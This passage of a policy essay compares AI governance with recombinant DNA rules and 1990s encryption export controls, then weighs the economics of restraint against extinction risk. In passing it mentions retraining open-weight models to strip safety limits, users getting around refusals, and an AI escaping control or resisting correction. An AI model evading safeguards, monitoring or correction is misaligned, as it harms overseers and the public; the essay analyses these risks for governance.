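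The closest equivalent to the power NIH had would be a licence that companies need before they can train or sell their most powerful systems. It would apply to every developer in the country at once, however they are funded, so no company would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying. It would not bind foreign developers, just as NIH's guidelines did not bind Biopreparat. Congress never passed such a law for recombinant DNA, but biologists wrote strict rules for themselves partly because it might.

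## Cryptography: why export controls failed to hold back copyable knowledge

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA rules because biologists needed its money. Writing encryption software takes only an ordinary computer and some mathematics, and anyone who has a copy can make another. From the early Cold War until 2000, the US government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Few civilians wanted it for most of that time, and after demand grew, the controls lasted about another decade.

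### Keys and the cost of guessing them

An encryption key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a personal computer in 1992 could find a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, searching all the 56-bit keys would have taken nearly 5,500 years.

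A government that wanted to allow some encryption but still read the messages could limit key length. But longer keys add almost no burden for users, so the government had to expect customers to ask for them as computers got faster.

### Why encryption counted as a weapon

For decades after the Second World War, strong ciphers were used almost exclusively by governments and armies, and American intelligence depended heavily on reading other countries' messages. The US government therefore classed encryption as a munition. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who feared that foreign targets would find it easier to keep vital information from US surveillance.

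A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed a State Department licence naming the product and the customer, but manufacturers who sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer would be. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on licensing decisions. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many buyers would wait.

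When the Commerce Department reviewed exports of ordinary dual-use goods, it considered whether foreign companies sold the same thing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the munitions law did not require the State Department to do so. The State Department could block a sale even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but the export rules affected Americans too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and two versions of a product cost more to develop than one. Many companies therefore sold the exportable version, with its weaker encryption, everywhere. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect on Americans at least as much as the effect on foreigners.

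### From a journal article to a printed book

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by some safe route. In their method, each person has two linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it. This lets strangers communicate securely over an open network, as they do when they shop online. A year later, three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical version, called RSA after their initials. British government mathematicians had found the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, but outsiders still found them independently.

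NSA officials tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts that the agency also warned an engineers' association that a cryptography conference would break the export rules. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. The agency eventually settled for asking researchers to show it their papers voluntarily before publication. Because the agency had lost control of the research, the government concentrated on products.

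In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People posted it on American websites and bulletin boards, and foreign users soon had copies. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case without explanation, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*

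In 1994 an engineer named Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. The department said he could export the book freely but not the disk. MIT Press then printed PGP's entire source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not try to stop it. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program.

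### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried a different approach by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with legal authority. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. Use of the chip would be voluntary, but the government planned to buy large numbers of them and hoped this would lead the rest of the market to follow.

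The cipher itself was strong. Its 80-bit keys had about 17 million times as many possibilities as those of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher the government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Outside experts estimated that it would be 36 years before breaking a Clipper key cost as little as breaking a DES key did then. This corresponds to the cost of computing halving every 18 months, once for each of the key's 24 extra bits.

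People objected mainly to the government's access. Only two of the 320 comments officials received were favourable. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone that the US government could tap. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a way around the police access. Each chip sent a block of data that the police needed to recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check that the block was genuine. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The chip's strong cipher would then protect his messages even from the government. The chip never caught on, but officials spent several more years trying to persuade companies to store spare keys for the police, often by offering easier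 export licences.

### A free-speech case and a code-breaking machine

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method and wanted to publish it as an academic paper, computer code, and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it later dropped its objection to the paper. He sued in 1995, arguing that the government was violating his freedom of speech.

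A district judge agreed that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In May 1999 two of the three appeals judges upheld her decision in Bernstein's favour. They found that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that cases sent to the president had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. They held that the licensing rules were therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking.

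According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor later that year so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein lost there in 2003 because the judge ruled that he no longer had standing to sue.

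Meanwhile, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, had undermined the government's position that 56-bit keys were secure enough. In July 1998 it announced that it had built a computer that could break DES. The machine took less than a year and less than $250,000 to build, and it found a key in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet.

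The machine tried 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken nine and a half days, and trying every 40-bit key less than 13 seconds. Customers increasingly wanted 128-bit keys, and trying all of those would have taken about 10²⁰ years. EFF published the machine's complete design only as a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime.

### From 40 bits to any length

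The government relaxed its rules in steps, each too late to satisfy customers. The table lists the main steps, as described by Diffie and Landau and by the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | What companies could export more easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with approved ciphers and keys of up to 40 bits |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to add a way to recover keys within two years |
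| September 1998 | 56-bit products to most countries, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, to most customers outside a few embargoed countries |
| October 2000 | Products for 23 friendly countries, including their governments, with less delay |

The 1996 change also moved control of most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the staff who handled it moved too. The rules remained strict, and the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy. The government relied on key length until the September 1999 announcement that led to the January 2000 rules. Even then, companies usually had to submit a product for one technical review, and the government kept tighter controls on equipment that protects large communications networks.

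### Why the government gave in

Free copying made the controls ineffective against determined users from 1991 on, but the government kept them for eight more years. It gave in when the controls became expensive and did less to protect intelligence gathering.

Export controls failed in large part because foreign companies also supplied encryption. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 university study that counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. On average, their products were about as good as American ones. The mathematics was public, so these companies did not need American code.

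Invented figures can show how foreign competition and a growing market changed the value of a unilateral export ban. Suppose that strong encryption abroad would do 100 units of harm to American intelligence. When American companies are the only suppliers and have few foreign customers, a ban prevents all 100 units of harm and loses 5 units in sales. Later, foreign companies can replace four-fifths of the banned products and the market is much bigger, so the same ban prevents only 20 units of harm and loses 50 in sales. The ban now leaves the United States worse off, although strong encryption harms intelligence as much as before.

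An agreement among the supplying countries might have reduced this leakage. In December 1998 the United States persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, though each country could decide how strictly to apply the rule. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies and that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from it. In June 2000 the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, and the United States responded with similar rules.

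American companies had by then persuaded many members of Congress that the controls were hurting business. A 1998 study by the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. EFF cites a 1993 estimate that products using DES earned more than $125 million a year, so the projection is plausible only if foreign customers would have rejected much larger products that lacked good encryption. Even without an exact figure, 258 House members sponsored a bill to remove most controls, and Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president, wanted Silicon Valley's support.

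Bernstein's case added to the pressure but didn't settle the matter. It concerned source code, whereas most commercial software reached customers in a form only machines could read. Other courts had rejected similar claims. The government announced its policy change four months after the appeals ruling and two weeks before the court withdrew that ruling. Officials may well have wanted to avoid a final decision against them.

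Encryption also had benefits that the original policy ignored. It protected banks, hospitals and companies from thieves and spies, and the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products with good security. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Diffie helped invent the technology, and Kehl and colleagues worked for a group that campaigned for it, so both accounts may be too critical of the government. The panel is a more reliable source, since many of its 16 members had worked for the government and 13 had security clearance.

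### What the controls achieved and what they left behind

Diffie and Landau say the controls worked for 40 of their 50 years, but this was partly because hardly any civilians wanted encryption for much of that time. The final decade was a harder test. Vermeer thinks the controls still very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could get it.

Export controls could not stop a drug dealer from installing PGP, but most people used whatever software came with their computers, so millions kept sending unencrypted messages. This mattered a great deal to the NSA, whose equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few messages were encrypted, encryption itself marked them as interesting, whereas widespread use of even weak encryption would have made this sorting much harder. The controls were therefore much better at preserving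 mass surveillance than at keeping cryptography from serious opponents.

Export controls also left flaws that lasted long after the rules changed. In the 1990s, companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into web software alongside the strong kind. A browser and a website agree on which method to use when they connect. In March 2015, researchers found that an attacker who could intercept the connection could trick many Apple and Android devices into accepting a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys need to be much longer than DES keys for the same security, and by then an attacker could break a 512-bit RSA key within hours and steal passwords. The attack, called FREAK, worked on at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Logjam, another attack based on export-grade encryption, followed two months later, and Vermeer reports that researchers found related weaknesses in police and emergency radios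 in 2023.

A weakness meant for foreigners thus endangered Americans 15 years after the policy ended. Engineers who build controls into AI chips, such as a remote off switch, would have to make sure criminals couldn't use those controls.

### A licence for model weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them as they copied PGP, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. People can also retrain this kind of model, called an open-weight model, to remove its safety limits.

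In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule, mostly about chips, that would also have required licences to export some model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if their developers had kept the weights private. Companies could still publish weights without a licence, because the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries.

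With the exemption, the rule would have stopped a company from sending its weights to a poorly guarded data centre abroad, but not from publishing them. This was less absurd than treating Karn's book and disk differently, since a licence can't restrict a file that everyone already has. But to keep a dangerous model from spreading, a government would have to act before the developer published it.

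A developer might then argue, like Bernstein, that publishing is speech, but the argument would be weaker for weights than for source code. The appeals judges protected source code because people write it to express ideas to other people, whereas nobody can understand what a model does by reading a trillion numbers. Printing the weights would also be impractical, since a trillion numbers at 5,000 to a page would fill 200 million pages, although they fit on a pocket-sized disk.

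An American rule would also miss many of the best open models because Chinese companies develop them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 58 on its general index. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model, and two other Chinese models were close behind. The gap of about 12 points can change quickly, since the top score had been 53 three weeks earlier. It also doesn't show how many months open models need to catch up, which matters more for deciding how long a restriction would be useful.

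### Scarce hardware and commercial secrecy

Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, so encryption never had a chokepoint like the chips needed to train frontier AI. Regulators lose that chokepoint for a model once someone publishes its weights. The largest open models need expensive chips to run, but a criminal can rent them by the hour, and smaller models run on a good laptop.

Companies that sold encryption software had to give each customer a copy. Leading American AI companies keep their weights on computers they control and sell access, so they also have a commercial reason to prevent copying. Export rules on private weights would mostly require what these companies already do, and would cost them much less than the 1990s controls cost software companies. Developers of open models have the opposite interest, because they attract users and outside programmers by giving the weights away.

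AI also differs from encryption in the harm it could do. Encryption mainly protects its users. A criminal with PGP can hide his messages, but it doesn't help him break into a hospital's computers. When the controls ended, governments lost some surveillance, and nearly everyone else became safer. An AI system that can design a toxin or attack a power grid could do direct damage, and distributing it widely wouldn't necessarily protect the victims. So although the history of encryption is good evidence that copies are hard to control, it gives little reason to expect that uncontrolled copying of AI will turn out well.

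### Restricted access to AI with strong cyber abilities

AI that finds flaws in software is harder to judge because it helps both defenders who repair the flaws and attackers who exploit them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after rating it the first of its models to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. Axios reported that the company would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access later.

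This resembles the old export licence, since the supplier checks who the customer is. It should be easier to enforce, because OpenAI can monitor how customers use the system and cut them off. The public version is also a little like export-grade encryption, but a model that refuses a request doesn't leave a weak key in someone else's browser. A clever user may still get around the refusals, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring.

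Restricted access can work even if it only delays the spread of an ability. Suppose that software companies need six months to find and fix the flaws that Astra can exploit. If open models took nine months to match Astra's abilities, the companies would have enough time, but if they took only four, attackers would have two months to exploit any remaining flaws. A delay helped the NSA much less, because it could not use the time to end its need for the surveillance that encryption would block.

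The delay helps only defenders who can use the restricted model or who receive its fixes. In the 1990s, opponents of export controls complained that criminals could get strong encryption while ordinary customers had only weak products. A small hospital or a foreign water company without access to Astra could face a similar problem if attackers used the best open model against it. OpenAI could reduce the danger by letting its testers look for flaws in widely used software first, because fixing a common program protects even organisations that have never used the model.

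## What restraint on AI would cost and save

Judging whether restraint is worthwhile requires estimates of what it would cost, what a disaster would cost, and how much restraint would lower the chance of one. American officials had all three estimates for CFCs, and economists had them for the Kyoto Protocol. For AI, only investment is well documented, and investment does not measure the cost of restraint.

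### What holding back would give up

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money goes on chips and data centres. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of the year, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations brought in. A year earlier the share was 64 per cent. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that investment by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

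The leading AI developers earn far less than that. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Nobody has audited either figure. Both are recent sales scaled up to a full year, so they can be well above what a fast-growing company has earned in the past twelve months.

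If Amazon cancels a data centre, it can use the money for something else. The country loses only the extra value that AI would have produced, plus whatever the company has already built and can't reuse. Investors are unsure how large that extra value is. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, says the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their latest results. If each company is spending partly to avoid falling behind the others, a limit on all of them would cost their shareholders less than the investment figures suggest.

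For a whole country, the cost of a year's delay depends mainly on how much AI would raise growth, so any dollar figure is mostly a guess. The United States produces roughly $29 trillion a year. If advanced AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 per cent, a year's delay would cost about $2.3 trillion in the first year. For as long as the fast growth lasted, the economy would stay about 7 per cent smaller than it would have been without the delay. If AI would add only a tenth of a percentage point, the first-year cost would be $29 billion. Forecasts differ even more widely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe some forecasts of a small rise in growth, but think growth could approach 20 or 30 per cent a year if AI took over all work.

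Delay can also lead to deaths. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation kept it off the market for up to ten years.

### How likely experts think a disaster is

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and released the results in 2024. The economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the median estimate of the risk to humanity's existence was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and the mean was over 10 per cent. The table shows that result beside others that Growiec and Prettner collected.

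| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, March 2026 | about 3% |
| AI researchers in the survey, median | 5% or 10% |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | about 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | about 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | over 95% |

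The highest estimate is more than 9,000 times the lowest. Many of the figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and some came from interviews. The figures also cover different events. Metaculus users estimated the chance that AI would kill all or nearly all people by 2100, while other definitions include a permanent loss of human control.

There is no past record from which to calculate a rate, so each estimate depends on a chain of judgements. Growiec and Prettner separate four of them. Let p₁ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals at first goes wrong later and resists correction. Then

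chance of disaster = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who puts all four probabilities at 50 per cent gets a total of about 19 per cent. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but gives it only a 30 per cent chance of taking over and puts p₃ at 30 per cent and p₄ at 50 per cent, gets about 20 per cent. The two would give almost the same answer in a survey, but a ban would look much less promising to the second, who thinks the AI is coming whatever happens and that keeping people in charge is the best protection. Growiec and Prettner made up their values for illustration, and know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

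Incentives may distort the answers too. A Metaculus user can safely predict human survival, because no one would be alive to score the prediction if it were wrong. Growiec and Prettner also cite research that found AI experts divided between those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't control.

The test depends on how much restraint would reduce the risk, so agreeing on the total risk would not be enough. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent should still expect little from his own country's restraint if he thinks a rival will build the same system anyway. If another person puts the risk at only 3 per cent but thinks a short delay for safety work would halve it, he should expect a reduction of 1.5 percentage points.

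### How much danger faster growth could justify

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk is then equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the growth is worth it. At an annual chance of 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent and people should stop using the AI immediately. Jones calls both rates "completely made up" and uses them to show that the right decision can reverse between two levels of risk that nobody can currently tell apart.

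At the lower rate, the decision to stop comes later, when people are richer and have more to lose by dying. How much later depends on how quickly extra money stops improving their lives. If each doubling of income adds as much well-being as the last, the best choice in Jones's model is to continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have faced a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

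His second model treats AI as a single gamble taken at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Well-being added by each doubling of income | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as much as the last | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

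If each doubling of consumption added as much as the last, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing and says much of economics assumes something closer to the lower two rows. In those rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because extra money soon adds little to people's lives. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, so people would be risking years of life to gain more of them. The strongest economic case for accepting danger from AI is therefore that it could advance medicine. That case would be much weaker if narrow systems built only for disease research could deliver most of the same progress.

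One commentary, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, points out that the economy could also grow without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. If growth would be 2 per cent anyway, AI adds only 8 percentage points in Jones's first model, and the highest annual risk worth accepting today falls from about 1.7 to 1.3 per cent. His second model already includes this ordinary growth. The commentary also adds the option of pausing to work on safety, which Jones left out, though he acknowledges that waiting could be best while the danger is still falling.

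Growiec and Prettner object that Jones treats the danger as over once people have survived the initial period, even though a system that behaves well at first could go wrong years later. They conclude that society should pay a great deal to reduce the danger, and that it might do best not to build such AI at all if the danger can't be eliminated. That conclusion can fail if well-being has no upper limit, as when each doubling of income adds as much well-being as the last.

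Other critics question what such work assumes about risk and growth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises it for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that an economy organised around growth makes dangerous AI more likely, so growth is partly a cause of the danger as well as compensation for it.

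Jones assumes a single planner who decides for everyone, as do Growiec and Prettner. Their results help to show when restraint is worthwhile for everyone together, but they can't show whether it is worthwhile for one country whose rival keeps building AI.

### What a smaller risk is worth

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

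The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the danger. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that danger, and spending an entire year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best amount is then 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the danger was very small or spending reduced it too little. Jones drew the danger at random from between 0 and 2 per cent, so these results are not evidence for any particular estimate of it.

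Broughel distrusts this kind of calculation. He warns of "Pascal's mugging", the argument that any sacrifice is justified to avoid even a tiny chance of human extinction. He wants evidence that the problem exists and that the remedy works instead. His warning applies less well to Jones, whose main case uses a 1 per cent risk and counts only people now alive, than to arguments that multiply a minute probability by trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to guard against catastrophes, without the extreme sacrifices that concern for the far future might require.

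A company can pay for safety research without slowing down, so that spending is not restraint. But Jones's method can also be used to judge restraint, because a reduction in risk is worth the same however a government achieves it.

### An example with four results

In this example, which uses invented figures, two equal blocs are developing advanced AI. Restraint would cost each of them $1 trillion in total, and a disaster would cost each $100 trillion. Lowering the chance of disaster by one percentage point is therefore worth $1 trillion to each bloc.

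| Cut from one bloc's restraint while the other builds | Cut if both hold back | Worth to a bloc alone | Worth to a bloc jointly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.4 points | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion | Fails both tests |
| 0.6 points | 1.2 points | $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.1 points | 2.2 points | $1.1 trillion | $2.2 trillion | Pays alone |
| 0 points | 1.2 points | 0 | $1.2 trillion | Assurance game |

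The top row resembles the Kyoto Protocol, which on the American estimates would have cost the United States more than the country gained, even if everyone had fully complied. The third row resembles CFCs, where American cuts were worth making whatever other countries did.

Changing the joint cut by about two percentage points moves AI from the Kyoto result to the CFC result. Expert estimates of the total danger differ by far more than that, so nobody can tell from current evidence which row describes AI.

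The size of the assumed loss matters just as much. A loss of $100 trillion is about three and a half years of American output, which a country could survive. At $10 million a life, the death of every American would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, and cutting its probability by just 0.03 percentage points would be worth $1 trillion. For someone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, restraint by one country alone is therefore worth its cost even at quite small probabilities, provided that it lowers the probability at all.

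### Harms that add up and harms one builder can cause

In the first three rows, a bloc that holds back removes its own half of the danger, whatever the other bloc does. Carbon emissions work roughly this way, because the climate responds to the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Each tonne a country doesn't emit prevents a little warming, even if its neighbour goes on emitting.

A single AI system that escaped human control could do all the damage by itself, for example by taking over the world's computer networks, and a second would then add little to the harm. The bottom row shows the case where either bloc's system alone carries the full 1.2 points of risk. A bloc that stops while the other builds pays $1 trillion and is no safer. If the other bloc has already stopped, stopping too removes the entire danger and is worth $1.2 trillion.

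*International Cooperation and the International Commons* notes that if each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a country has less reason to cut its emissions when other countries cut theirs. With AI of the kind in the bottom row, by contrast, a country has more reason to hold back when others do. Barrett adds that countries can sustain cooperation in games of this second kind without an outside enforcer.

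But the bottom row assumes that the two systems would fail together, so that the second adds no further risk. That could happen if both blocs use the same training methods and those methods have the same hidden flaw. Suppose instead that each system has its own separate 1.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which makes the combined chance about 2.4 per cent if both blocs build. A bloc that stops cuts that by nearly 1.2 points, so restraint is worthwhile even if the other bloc builds. This is then no longer an assurance game, although one system is still enough for a disaster. Accidents caused by one laboratory's careless security are more likely to be separate. The danger from AI is probably a mixture of shared and separate failures, and better evidence about why systems fail would help to show which matters more.

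The number of builders matters a great deal when any one of them can cause the whole harm. In the bottom row, a bloc should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 83 per cent likely to do the same. If it is 90 per cent sure, its restraint is worth $1.08 trillion, slightly more than the cost. If it has two rivals and is 90 per cent sure of each separately, the chance that both hold back is 81 per cent, and its restraint is worth $0.97 trillion, less than the cost. A little doubt can therefore prevent an agreement among three builders that would have worked between two.

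Limiting access to AI would prevent some kinds of misuse more reliably than others. Each extra fraudster with a good AI system adds some harm, so any limit on access helps a little. But a terrorist designing a virus needs only one capable system and will use whichever has the weakest safeguards, so strict rules at most companies may achieve nothing. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones suggests that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. If an AI system could help anyone build a comparable weapon, the risk would depend on how many people had access to such systems as well as how many developers made them.

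### What the test leaves out

The example includes no reward for being first, but a valuable monopoly can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, as it could with the bomb. In the bottom row, a bloc whose rival has stopped gains only $0.2 trillion on balance by stopping too, so a monopoly worth more than that, in profits or military power, would turn this game into a prisoner's dilemma. Four American companies are investing more than three times that amount this year.

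National totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Jones points out that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth, because extra income adds more to their well-being. In his first model, if each doubling of income adds half as much well-being as the last, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an annual risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8 per cent. But this assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. A worker who loses his job to AI faces the danger without the income growth, while an AI company's shareholders make large gains and share the danger with billions of other people. Jones therefore expects companies left to themselves to choose badly, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Restraint can also be unfair. Broughel warns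 that licences tend to protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork, from smaller competitors.

People in countries outside the two blocs would also be in danger, and they might have no say in the decision. Counting their losses would raise the estimated value of restraint to the world, but it would not give either bloc a selfish reason to choose it.

The recommended spending of 15.8 per cent of output in Jones's 2025 paper also leaves out future people. Counting just one future generation, as large as the present population, raises it to 29.5 per cent. His earlier paper shows that concern for the future can also favour accepting the risk of extinction, if AI would lengthen lives. If AI made consumption unlimited, and each doubling of income added half as much well-being as the last, giving more weight to the future would lower the acceptable chance of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1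 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, giving more weight to the future would raise the acceptable chance from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. Jones admits that his method treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, since nobody would be left to recover.

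Learning more before building is valuable because a disaster might be permanent, while a government can end a pause whenever it likes. Suppose the two blocs think it equally likely that joint restraint would cut the danger by 0.4 points or by 2 points. The average is 1.2, so committing to restraint now gives each an expected net gain of $0.2 trillion. Now suppose a short joint pause would cost each bloc $0.1 trillion and reveal the true figure. They could then hold back only if the figure was 2 points, which would double each bloc's expected net gain to $0.4 trillion. The value of the pause depends on whether researchers have experiments ready that could settle the question.

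## How long control took, and whether it needs a disaster

Estimates of danger and cost are of little use if governments take decades to act on them. The table gives two delays, both counted from when experts first warned others that a technology could do serious harm. The first runs until a rule bound people in one country, and the second until a treaty bound many countries.

| | First expert warning | First binding national rule | First binding international rule |
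|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1978: US ban on most sprays (4 years) | 1989: Montreal Protocol in force (15 years) |
| Carbon dioxide | 1965: report to the US president | 1990: Finland's carbon tax (25 years) | 2005: Kyoto Protocol in force (40 years) |
| Nuclear weapons | 1939: Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie | 1946: US Atomic Energy Act (7 years) | 1970: Non-Proliferation Treaty in force (31 years) |
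| Recombinant DNA | 1973: vote at a scientific conference | 1976: NIH guidelines (3 years) | None for laboratory research |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the planet, but he expected the warming to be beneficial. The 1965 report to President Johnson included a warning that the change could be harmful. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, but did not ask other laboratories to withhold their results until 1939. The Atomic Energy Act gave the American government a monopoly but put no limit on its own bombs, so seven years understates how long it took to control nuclear weapons.

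Choosing other reasonable dates changes the length of the waits more than their order. Counting from 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much warming to expect, cuts the wait for a carbon dioxide treaty from 40 years to 26. Counting only to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests cuts the nuclear wait from 31 years to 24. The wait for a CFC treaty is still the shortest. The two quickest national rules, on CFC sprays and on gene splicing, were also the cheapest to obey.

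Encryption doesn't fit the table because the controls came before the technology was public. It is instead an example of governments being slow to drop a rule. The export rules lasted about 23 years after Diffie and Hellman published their method in 1976, and eight and a half years after PGP put strong encryption on ordinary computers.

AI is already subject to limited binding rules. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a little over two years later, or well over a decade after the first warnings from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. These rules mostly require developers to document their models and assess the risks. They do not forbid anyone to build a particular system, whereas the NIH prohibited certain recombinant DNA experiments.

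### How fast AI changes in the meantime

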